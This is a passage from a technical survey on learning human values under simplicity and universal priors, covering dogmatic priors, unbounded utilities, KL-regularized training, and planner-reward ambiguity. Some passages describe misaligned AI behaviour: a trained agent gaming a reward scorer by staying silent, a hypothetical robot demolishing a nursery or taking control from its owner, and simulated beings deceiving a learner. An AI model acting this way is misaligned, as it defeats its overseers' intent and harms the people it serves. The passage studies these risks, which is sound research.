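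For the laundry robot, each evening's evidence favors the true function over "rug" by about half a bit on average. At that rate, overcoming a 500-bit handicap would take about 990 evenings, or 2.7 years. If the rival differs from the true function only in how it values knocking down the nursery wall, no amount of watching the laundry will overcome the handicap.

The theorem also puts no limit on the handicap until someone chooses a language. A designer can take any computable reward function, make the single bit 0 a complete program for it, and have every other program begin with 1. That function then has a weight of at least one half, and the prior is still universal. The choice of language can thus lift either the true function or a wrong one above the one-half threshold.

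Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly this can turn out for AIXI. Take any computable policy, such as standing still, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Starting from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, they define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows the policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever once it departs from it. The new prior is

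$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This prior still gives every computable environment positive weight. But while the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent stays 99% sure that any departure leads to permanent misery, and it values a departure at no more than 0.0099. As long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from standing still, it will keep doing so and won't get the evidence that could change its belief, which only a departure could provide.

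Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. For an agent that cares about only its first $m$ steps, they also construct an indifference prior, under which every policy is equally good. Every program in the underlying language begins with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's actions, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. They admit that this language is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, but there is no generally accepted definition of a natural one.

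A value learner is in a somewhat better position than AIXI. The corresponding hypothesis is a reward function that pays normally until the robot moves and 0 afterwards. AIXI would have to move to test it, but a value learner can also watch people, and someone may ask it to carry a basket. Under a fixed model of how people choose, that request is strong evidence against the hypothesis. (If the model of how people choose is open too, the request could be a mistake, a problem that simplicity priors don't remove.)

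Exploration is the standard solution. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves that the value of Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and acts on it for a while, converges to the optimal value. To get a guarantee on regret as well, Leike assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which does not hold for a robot that does irreversible damage while exploring.

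Pareto optimality, which already looks like a weak guarantee, also becomes trivial under a universal prior. Giving each candidate positive weight makes a learner's decisions Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. The same is true for reward functions because, whatever plan the robot chooses, some program gives that plan a reward of 1 and every other plan 0, so no alternative can be at least as good according to every candidate.

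### Cutting the list short

Nobody can compute the exact weights. Finding the shortest program for a reward function requires knowing which shorter programs ever return an answer, and no general procedure can determine this. A search can find shorter and shorter programs, but it can't in general confirm that it has found the shortest.

The obvious workaround is to consider only programs of up to $L$ bits. The true function then has zero weight if its shortest program is longer than that, which is the original problem again. The number of bit strings also doubles with every extra bit:

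| Maximum length $L$ | Bit strings | Time to check them at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.1 billion | 2 seconds |
| 50 | 2.3 quadrillion | 26 days |
| 70 | $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 75,000 years |
| 100 | $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ | 80 trillion years |

A billion programs per second is optimistic when each one has to process video. Thirty bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, is unlikely to be enough to describe what a sleeping child looks like, let alone what people value.

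A designer could use a language with built-in commands for concepts such as "asleep", "door" and "child". This is sensible and could make it feasible to find the true function, but the learner would then depend on the designer's vocabulary, much as earlier learners depended on a list of features. Sterkenburg thinks it is more helpful to examine such built-in biases carefully than to aim for universality. Any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and cutoffs, so we can infer almost nothing about how well a learner will do from the fact that it is an approximation.

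Some programs never finish, so a practical scheme also needs a time limit. A method that goes back to Levin divides the available computing steps among programs by length, giving a program of $\ell$ bits a share of $2^{-\ell}$. With a trillion steps, a 30-bit program gets 931 steps and a 40-bit program gets less than one. As the budget grows, every program that can finish eventually gets enough steps to do so, which is an advantage over a fixed cutoff. At any given budget, though, the learner is computable, so Putnam's argument applies and some computable person will defeat it.

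Sterkenburg cites a dilemma that Neth posed in 2023. Defenders of universal priors answer the objection about language by saying that different languages lead to the same predictions in the long run. They answer the objection about computability by proposing approximations. But the approximations don't all converge to the same predictions, so the two answers don't work together.

Planning adds further difficulty. According to Leike, AIXI's best action is not limit computable, though a limit-computable agent can come within any fixed margin of the best. That agent's choice of action eventually settles, but an observer cannot tell when it has, so the current choice may be a harmful one that further computation would change.

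### A short list with a universal distribution behind it

In *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes*, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) describe an agent that keeps a short list of explicit hypotheses and leaves the universal distribution implicit. Each hypothesis is a law that predicts some features of the world, such as "going from the office to the kitchen leads to the coffee machine". Another law might predict that the same route leads to the street. A separate process proposes new laws, and the agent drops any law that an observation contradicts.

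The probability that the process proposes a law $\tau$ is the product of two factors: the probability that $\tau$ is true given the history so far, and the probability that the process considers it at all, which is

$$2^{-K(\tau \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)}.$$

The exponent is the length of the shortest program that outputs $\tau$ given the earlier proposals $s_1, \dots, s_n$. A small variation on an earlier law therefore needs only a short program, even if the law itself was complicated.

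The agent chooses actions by assuming it is in the world with the highest attainable reward among those its surviving laws allow. Either it gets that reward or it refutes a law. It can't refute more laws than the process has proposed, so once the true laws are on the list, the number of errors is bounded.

This arrangement bears on two problems with the catch-all hypothesis. The first is how to treat a new hypothesis that fits old data perfectly because someone tailored it to them. In the laundry example, the hypothesis that the person wanted exactly the twenty observed routes has a likelihood about 7,000 times that of the true function, a gain of 12.8 bits. But an efficient code based on the true choice probabilities needs about 13 bits to record those routes. A program that memorizes them loses roughly as much in prior weight as it gains in fit, so it has no real advantage over the true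 function. A universal prior thus gives a principled way to set the new hypothesis's prior, though the result depends on the choice of language.

The second is the catch-all's undefined likelihood. If a universal mixture stands behind "none of the above", the catch-all gives the data a probability. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.1, "rug" has 0.3, and the true function has a weight of $2^{-20}$ within the catch-all. After twenty evenings, the true function alone makes the catch-all at least 1/5,800 as probable as "rug", and after about 25 more evenings the two are equally probable. The designer can't compute the catch-all's exact likelihood, but a search through programs can find lower bounds on it. Each lower bound gives an upper bound on the probability of the listed candidates, which makes Barnard's objection much weaker. The programs that the search finds also assign rewards to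 actions, so this catch-all can help the robot choose.

Sunehag and Hutter's own guarantees don't carry over so easily. Their agent observes its reward as a feature of the world, and a wrong law eventually contradicts something it sees. A value learner never observes the person's reward. Under the noisily rational model, the person's choices never contradict a candidate, so the list would only grow. Optimism is also a dangerous rule for a robot that doesn't know what people want. If one surviving candidate assigned an enormous reward to demolishing the nursery, the optimistic robot would demolish it. Sunehag and Hutter note that assuming the best of all possible worlds carries big risks.

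### Utilities that grow faster than probabilities shrink

Even a learner that could compute its posterior might be unable to use it. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent with a single computable utility function and a positive prior on every computable environment. If the utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of any untested action doesn't converge.

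The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver function, $B(n)$, defined as the largest output that any of the first $n$ programs produces in a fixed numbering. For any computable function $f$, $B(n)$ is at least $f(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. For each $n$, one can turn whichever of these programs has the largest output into an environment that agrees with everything the agent has observed and yields a utility of at least $B(n)$. De Blanc assumes a computable lower bound on the prior, so the probability of that environment can't shrink faster than a certain computable function of $n$. Infinitely many environments therefore have a utility multiplied by probability of at least 1, and the sum that defines expected utility doesn't converge. The 2009 paper extends the result to agents that act repeatedly.

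With a prior over reward functions, one doesn't even need Busy Beaver numbers, because the hypotheses themselves can name large rewards. Let $R_m$ agree with "rug" about every laundry route but give $2^m$ for knocking down the nursery wall. A program for it needs some fixed number of bits $c$ and about $2\log_2 m$ more to specify $m$. Its contribution to the expected reward of demolition is then about

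$$2^{-c - 2\log_2 m} \cdot 2^m = \frac{2^{m-c}}{m^2}.$$

With $c = 100$ and $m = 120$, this is 73, and it grows without limit as $m$ increases. Another family of programs gives $-2^m$ instead, so the total doesn't diverge to either positive or negative infinity. Watching the laundry doesn't help, since all these functions make the same predictions about it.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem, including uncomputable utility functions and a smaller class of environments, and suggests that the simplest may be a bounded utility function. A value learner can similarly clip every program's output to the range from 0 to 1. All its expected rewards then exist, because the weights add up to at most 1. The drawback is that, as with any common scale, a reward function with one extreme outcome has little influence on ordinary decisions.

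With bounded rewards, the universal prior gives some guidance about unfamiliar plans. A program that rewards an undamaged house might explain why someone carries a ladder carefully around corners, and it also gives demolition a low reward without any extra bits. The catch-all without content couldn't make such connections. Where the evidence doesn't suggest a connection, however, the robot's valuation depends on details of the programming language. If two programs differ only in whether they reward or punish demolition, and the one that rewards it is 3 bits shorter, that program has eight times the weight. Considering only those two programs, the robot would value demolition at 8/9.

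### Simple exceptions in new situations

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a program treats new situations as an exception. They consider a common way of training language models, in which developers reward a model for good results but penalize it for departing from a base model that imitates people. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, and developers hope it will keep the trained model from doing anything people would never do.

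Cohen and colleagues suppose that the base model is a Bayesian imitator with a prior based on program length. For every program that describes how people act, there is a variant that acts the same way until some event $E$ first happens, and then pursues the reward by any means. The variant needs only $\Delta$ extra bits of code to specify $E$, the reward, a search for good plans and one more number that the construction requires. The variant and the original make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so the variant keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight, however much data arrives before then.

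If $\Delta$ is 20, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million when $E$ occurs. Sampling from the imitator would then be fairly safe. But an agent trained to maximize reward can make the switch nearly certain with a total divergence from the imitator of only about 20 bits. More training data helps only by making it harder to find simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

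They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher and Mixtral played a student. The agent earned reward when the student replied in positive terms, as scored by a separate program. It could depart from Mixtral's predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats (units of natural logarithm) per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent departed very little from Mixtral's predictions. With 10 nats, the agent did this some of the time.

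A 10-nat budget is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behavior certain, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the untrained model's transcripts over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons. The test involved only six agents, after the researchers discarded one that hadn't learned well enough. The experiment shows a trained agent exploiting simple behavior that its imitator failed to rule out. It doesn't confirm the claim that reward-seeking plans have short programs, because silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns.

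For a value learner, the corresponding hypothesis is a reward function that makes an exception when something unprecedented happens. These exceptions are less dangerous if rewards are bounded. A learner that maximizes expected reward can't simply select the exception that promises the most reward, and an exception with a millionth of the original reward function's weight has only a millionth of its influence. But the prior contains a great many exceptions, and the theorem doesn't limit their combined weight.

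Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that some of these exceptions could be deliberate. A short program can simulate the physics of a universe, and intelligent beings might evolve in it. If they realized that someone elsewhere was relying on a universal prior, they could make their universe's output match that person's data and then change it just before an important decision. Since the beings find the pattern in the data themselves, the program could be shorter than a direct description of the data. One reply is that simulating a universe takes vast computation, so a prior that also penalizes running time would give such programs little weight. Another is that singling out this particular learner also takes bits, and a program that simply locates the learner in our own universe might need no more. The bound on log loss also limits how often the beings can mislead the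 learner, although once may be enough. Nobody has measured the program lengths involved, so the dispute remains open.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. It ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the true model of the person is among the kept hypotheses, an action that the person would never take gets probability zero, and no exception can make it available.

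If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true model's prior weight, the true model stays among the kept hypotheses forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a weight of $2^{-20}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\alpha$ must be below about one in a hundred million. A smaller weight requires a smaller $\alpha$, which makes the imitator keep more hypotheses and ask for help more often. The requests still become rarer over time, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator or approximate it well. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend substituting an ensemble of models where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

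## Inferring rewards from behaviour under a simplicity prior

The universal prior over reward functions came with a fixed model of how people choose. A designer who doubts that model can extend the prior to cover different ways of choosing. Every computable combination of a reward function and a way of choosing then has positive probability, including the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner with this prior can still fail to find out what a person wants, even when it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and so has nothing more to learn from watching.

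### Planners and compatible pairs

A policy assigns an action to every state the person could be in, and a planner $p$ turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. If $\dot\pi$ is the person's actual policy, the pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with it when

$$p(R) = \dot\pi.$$

The learner has to pick the right planner and reward function from all the pairs compatible with the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any reward function and any policy, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy. The person's behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function.

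A uniform prior over planners doesn't help identify the reward function. With $n$ candidate reward functions and $m$ possible policies, there are $m^n$ planners, because a planner maps each reward function to one of $m$ policies. For any given reward function, $m^{n-1}$ planners map it to the observed policy. The likelihood of that policy is therefore $1/m$ under every reward function, so the posterior over reward functions equals the prior.

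Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. It also leads to the same half-maximal regret bound as for corrupted rewards. A reviewer of an earlier draft of their paper thought this part added little to the result for corrupted rewards, and that the main contribution was the argument about simplicity.

Inverse reinforcement learning leaves some ambiguity even when the planner is known, though it is milder. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that the behavior of noisily rational planners that look ahead determines the reward function only up to a "potential", a term that gives the person credit for entering certain states and takes it back when they leave. Watching people in varied environments can make such ambiguity matter less in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement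 Learning* (2026) reports a proof that the learned rewards carry over to new environments if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states.

Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because the policy already covers every situation. The theorem also applies to asking the person what they want, because an answer is another action, and for any reward function there is a planner that produces that answer.

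### The degenerate pairs in a small example

A smaller version of the laundry example has two states and two actions. The child is either asleep or awake, and the person goes through the kitchen or along the hallway. The route doesn't affect whether the child sleeps the next evening, so only the immediate reward matters. When the child is asleep, the reward is 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hallway. When the child is awake, it is 0 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the hallway, which is shorter. The person's planner is biased by habit. It always selects the route that is best when the child is asleep, so the person goes through the kitchen every evening.

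Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs that fit any policy $\pi$. The first combines an indifferent planner, which returns $\pi$ for every reward function, with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. The third combines an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward function $-R_\pi$.

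They obtain another pair by negating both halves of the true one. The negated planner $-p$ is defined by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so $-p(-R) = p(R)$ and the negated pair produces the same behaviour as the true one. Under this pair, the person wants the opposite of what they really want and consistently fails to get it.

| Pair | Asleep: kitchen, hallway | Awake: kitchen, hallway | Best policy for these rewards | True reward for one evening of each kind |
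|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 | Kitchen if asleep, hallway if awake | 1.5 |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything | −1 to 1.5 |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Always kitchen | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Always hallway | −0.5 |
| Negated true | −1, 1 | 0, −0.5 | Hallway if asleep, kitchen if awake | −1 |

All five pairs correctly predict that the person will always use the kitchen, but a robot that takes over the laundry would behave very differently depending on which pair it believed. With the greedy pair, it would copy the person, including the pointless detour when the child is awake, and with the negated pair, it would do as badly as possible.

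### Why the wrong pairs are simple

A simplicity prior gives each pair the weight $2^{-K(p,R)}$, where $K$ is again Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that contrived pairs don't need long programs.

Given any compatible pair, a short program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A second short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, it needs only a loop that looks for the action with the highest reward and a test of whether an action is the one the policy prescribes. If the whole conversion adds at most $c$ bits to any pair, it adds at most $c$ bits to the simplest one, so

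$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le \min_{p(R)=\dot\pi} K(p,R) + c.$$

A short program can also negate a pair. Negating the pair twice restores the original, so $K(p,R)$ and $K(-p,-R)$ differ by at most $c$ bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language "$c$-reasonable" if it can express all these conversions within $c$ bits. They prove both results for any such language but leave it to intuition how small $c$ must be. As with other universal priors, a contrived language could give the true pair the shortest program of any pair.

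Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length seems to penalize the greedy planner, which has to check every action against the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this penalty by giving planners access to the reward function's source code. A planner can then detect a function of the form "is this what the policy would do?" and run the policy directly. The indifferent planner is already fast. Penalizing only the planner's complexity favors the greedy pair, while penalizing only the reward function's favors the indifferent one. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex still allows mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent when the child is asleep and greedy when the child is awake.

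A learner could also average over all the pairs instead of choosing the simplest. In the example, each reward function and its negative then cancel to the extent that their weights are equal, and the zero reward contributes nothing. Suppose negation makes the true and greedy pairs longer by the same number of bits. The average is then a weighted sum of the true reward function and $R_\pi$. The robot takes the hallway past an awake child only if the true pair has more than twice the weight of the greedy one. Otherwise, it copies the person. If the negated versions were shorter, the robot would do the opposite of what it should, even when the child was asleep.

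### Is the reasonable pair more complex?

The proofs don't rule out that the true pair is itself among the simplest, with the degenerate pairs a few bits more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that this is unlikely. Their conjecture concerns "reasonable" pairs, meaning those that agree with human judgments about rationality. They don't define these formally, because a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

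Their first argument is that human irrationality takes a lot of information to describe. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of that effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also implies how far the person falls short of their own goals in every state, whereas the degenerate pairs contain none of this detail.

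The second argument is that even someone who knew the whole policy would have to make many further choices to reach a particular reasonable pair. Americans and Indians in one study gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. People disagree about which choices in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can change what people say about their own values. A reasonable pair therefore also contains information about the person making the judgment. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to extract preferences from behavior.

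The reviewer who preferred the simplicity argument also thought the earlier draft hadn't justified its assumption that human biases remain complex even given the policy. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation, but the assumption is still unproved.

### The shortest way to generate the behavior

Critics of the paper accept its proofs but dispute its conjecture. They mainly argue that a program for a degenerate pair has to generate the person's policy. If the shortest way to do that is to apply the reasonable planner to the true reward function, every degenerate pair contains the reasonable pair plus a few extra bits. A learner that searched for the simplest pair would then find the reasonable one first.

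The conjecture's supporting arguments don't exclude this. Human behavior is complex too, so a very complex pair might still be its shortest description. Extra information also doesn't imply extra complexity. For example, a short rule that generates a long table also gives the entry that would have come next, which the table doesn't contain, and the rule may still be the table's simplest description.

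The critics draw an analogy with physics, where laws turn initial conditions into a history of the world. One can write degenerate "laws" that ignore the initial conditions and just output the history, but few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics. Defenders of the conjecture answer that predicting the history corresponds to predicting the policy, and a simplicity prior may well be enough for that. The critics reply that physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions, to work out what would have happened if things had been different. The analogy is weaker if, as some defenders think, the world follows simple laws but no single reward function drives a human brain.

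The failure to find a simple procedure for recovering the reasonable pair from the policy is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it looks. If the critics are right, a short program could recover the pair by running every program of the right length until one produced the policy. Specifying the length takes only about 30 bits for a program of a billion bits, but the search would never finish in practice, so nobody would have found such a procedure by studying people. The disagreement between human judges is a better argument for the conjecture. If equally sensible judges would settle on a thousand different pairs, singling out most of those pairs takes about ten bits beyond the policy.

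Suppose the five pairs in the table are the only candidates, and each wrong pair is 5 bits longer than the true one. The true pair then has 89% of the weight. If each wrong pair is only 2 bits longer, the true pair's share falls to 50%, and if the three degenerate pairs are 20 bits shorter than the true one, it falls to about one in three million. Further observation can't change these shares, because all the pairs make the same predictions. So even if the critics are right, the learner's confidence in the true reward function depends on small differences in length that could change with the programming language.

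Simplicity sometimes seems to help people judge motives. Suppose someone praises helping the poor but gives little, and only in public. "Wants to look generous" is a simpler explanation than "wants to help" plus a list of excuses, and many people would accept it for that reason. But the simplest account of a whole brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. Someone would then have to decide which parts count as goals on grounds other than simplicity.

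### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. It can't derive these from observation alone. People often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions. Explicitly excluding the three degenerate pairs takes only a couple of bits, but leaves others that are almost as bad, such as the pair whose planner is indifferent in one state and greedy in the other.

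One source of assumptions is the process behind a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want his money, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other here. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she wants the money. If it estimates from Bob's confident manner that she will probably lose, and calls for that reason, she wants him to win. This interpretation requires knowing what the algorithm's variables mean, which is much harder for a brain than for a labeled program.

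Armstrong's later essay *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent: its behavior, its algorithm, and its algorithm with labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences". A learner can't get the labels only by requiring that the parts connect in the right way. The part labeled "action selector" could contain the whole algorithm while the part labeled "preferences" only passed signals along. This is nearly the same as the indifferent planner. The essay proposes adding richer assumptions, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. In the optimistic case, a few of these are enough for the learner to work out the rest, but beliefs, preferences and biases may be so entangled that even many examples don't separate them.

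One commenter on the essay objected that preferences might not be part of the algorithm at all, only a way for observers to interpret it. Another objected that separating out preferences can make a description shorter. When two hockey teams switch ends, it is easier to say that each team's goal has changed than to describe every player's new movements. This example supports the critics' hypothesis, at least for agents whose goals can change while their skills stay the same.

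Armstrong's research agenda builds a utility function from many "partial preferences", small judgments within a person's own mental model, such as that one painting is better than another. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people supply the assumptions, definitions and method, and the AI does most of the inference. *Simple and composite partial preferences* proposes eliciting these preferences with brief hypothetical situations, but notes that some reactions are more complicated. One of its examples asks whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame cathedral to save a relic if there is a 10% chance that all of them will die. The AI then sorts the preferences by level, with preferences about preferences at the top, and combines them from the top down, according to *Some comments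 on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*. Different assumptions could produce a different utility function for the same person, and the person's behavior wouldn't show which was right.

The assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose the shopping assistant shows advertisements so effective that the owner buys whatever they promote. In one compatible pair, the owner is rational and likes the promoted goods, while in another, the owner's wishes are unchanged and the planner has been overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where their policy does badly by their own reward function. They point out that this definition has no natural baseline, so merely failing to make someone perfectly rational would also count. A robot designed to maximize an irrational person's reward could also have a reason to take control away from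 them.

### Learning from tasks with known rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result and replace assumptions about the planner with data. They collect behaviour from tasks whose reward functions are already known and train a neural network to predict the reward of any state from the behaviour. The known rewards would rule out a degenerate pair that fits the behaviour equally well, because it gets those rewards wrong. They prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predictions converge to the average reward under the correct posterior, provided the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

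In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in a target position. The only demonstrations the network received were gestures in which an arm reached towards the target without picking anything up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the initial distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards. Three imitation methods made no progress. The network also worked with demonstrations that always aimed at the wrong place, as long as different goals still produced different behaviour.

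This took 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labeled with their rewards. In a simpler reaching task with misleading demonstrations, the score was 93% with that many tasks and labels but 50% with 80 tasks and 100 labels per task. When the labeled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without achieving the goal.

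An earlier paper, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), also used known rewards, but first trained a model of the planner and then searched for the reward function that best explained new behavior. Schwarzer and colleagues' direct method did at least as well in every condition on that paper's benchmark, which consists of small grid worlds with six kinds of biased demonstrator.

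These results are good evidence that a learner can infer rewards from badly biased behavior without a model of the bias. But the labels came from simulators. For a real person, somebody would have to know what the person wanted in the training tasks, for example because they had told the person what to do. The learner would then have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistake when pursuing their own goals as when following instructions. Observing people pursue their own goals can't confirm that assumption without labels for what they wanted.

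### How much an assumed planner contributes

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how an observer's assumptions limit what the observer can learn about a person who is still finding out what they like. The weaker of the paper's two assumptions is that the person has "no regret", meaning that the average gap between their rewards and those of the best option shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn which option is best but not, in general, how good the others are. For example, someone who always takes the same option might value only that option or like all the options equally.

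Under this assumption, a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person did last and 0 to everything else is enough to match the person's best choices. This is essentially the greedy pair's reward function, which is therefore adequate for someone who learns to choose well in a fixed setting. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a reward function that identifies only the best action may be of little use in a different environment.

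Their stronger assumption is that the person's choices approach noisy rationality with a known $\beta$. The observer can then recover the differences between rewards from how often the person chooses each option, with an average error that shrinks over time. For two options that the person chooses with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the difference is

$$R_1 - R_2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{q_1}{q_2}.$$

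If someone takes the kitchen 85% of the time and the hallway 15%, the kitchen is worth 1.73 more than the hallway at $\beta = 1$ and 0.87 more at $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = -1$ it would be worth 1.73 less, which is the negated pair again. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rule this out by requiring $\beta \geq 0$.

A good fit to a person's behaviour doesn't confirm the assumption that they are noisily rational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is noisily rational for some reward function. If the person isn't noisily rational, the reward function that fits their behaviour may not be theirs.

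Merker and colleagues infer part of the planner together with the reward. They assume that when the robot's explanation draws attention to a neglected feature, the person's reward function stays the same but their reliability on each feature can change. They therefore fit one set of reward weights and two sets of reliability values, one for the demonstrations before the explanation and one for those after it. The assumption is plausible for a robot arm carrying a cup, but would fail if the explanation changed what the person wanted.

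Once the planner is known, irrationality can even make inference easier. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever lies beyond it, so an observer learns nothing about which of two rewards they prefer. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

The same mistakes mislead a learner that assumes the wrong planner. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that a learner assuming noisy rationality is guaranteed to find the right policy only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. The person in the two-state example doesn't do this when the child is awake. The learner would conclude from the detour that the kitchen is the better route, and would grow more confident with every further evening it observed.

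## Learners that model each other: the grain-of-truth problem

Except for the person who enjoyed surprising the robot, the people in these examples behaved the same way whatever the robot believed about them. Real people may adapt to a machine that is learning from them. They might exaggerate a preference to get it across, or change their routine to avoid the machine. The robot then needs hypotheses about someone who has hypotheses about the robot. Even a very rich prior can leave out the truth here, because the robot acts on its prior and the person reacts to what the robot does.

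### Matching pennies on laundry night

Suppose the laundry robot wants to help carry the basket, so it tries to take the same route as the person, who would rather be alone. Each evening both choose the kitchen or the hallway at the same moment. The robot scores 1 if they choose the same route, and the person scores 1 if they don't. This is the game of matching pennies. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both to choose each route with probability 1/2.

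Suppose the person and the robot each believe that the other takes the kitchen with a fixed but unknown probability, and each starts with a uniform prior over it. After seeing the other take the kitchen $k$ times in $n$ evenings, each predicts the kitchen with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ and chooses the better route, or the kitchen if there is a tie. The person then takes the hallway on evenings 2 to 6 and the kitchen on evenings 7 to 10. On those last four evenings, the robot predicts the kitchen with probabilities of 25%, 33%, 40% and 45%, although the person is certain to take it.

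Over time, both take each route about half the time, so an outside observer might think they had reached the equilibrium. But the history fully determines each evening's choice, and the robot never learns to predict it. Foster and Young (2001) explain this failure in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. The prior covers every fixed probability, but a person who responds to a forecast doesn't use one, so the person's strategy is outside the prior's support.

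The designer could add the person's actual rule to the robot's prior. The robot would learn the rule and meet the person every evening. But if the person can also extend their prior, they will notice and switch to a better rule, which the robot's prior may again leave out.

### Kalai and Lehrer's problem

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies a game that the same players repeat forever, in which everyone sees all the moves and knows their own payoffs. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give the others' actual strategies positive probability, however small. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if all the players have such beliefs and play best responses to them, they learn to predict one another, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

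To satisfy the condition, one needs a class of strategies $\mathcal{P}$ and a prior $w$ over it such that

$$w(\pi) > 0 \text{ for every } \pi \in \mathcal{P}, \qquad \text{and some best response to } w \text{ is in } \mathcal{P}.$$

The second requirement is the hard one. A class that contains only one equilibrium's strategies meets it trivially but leaves the learners nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response but is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive probability. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a class between these extremes that is large enough to be interesting.

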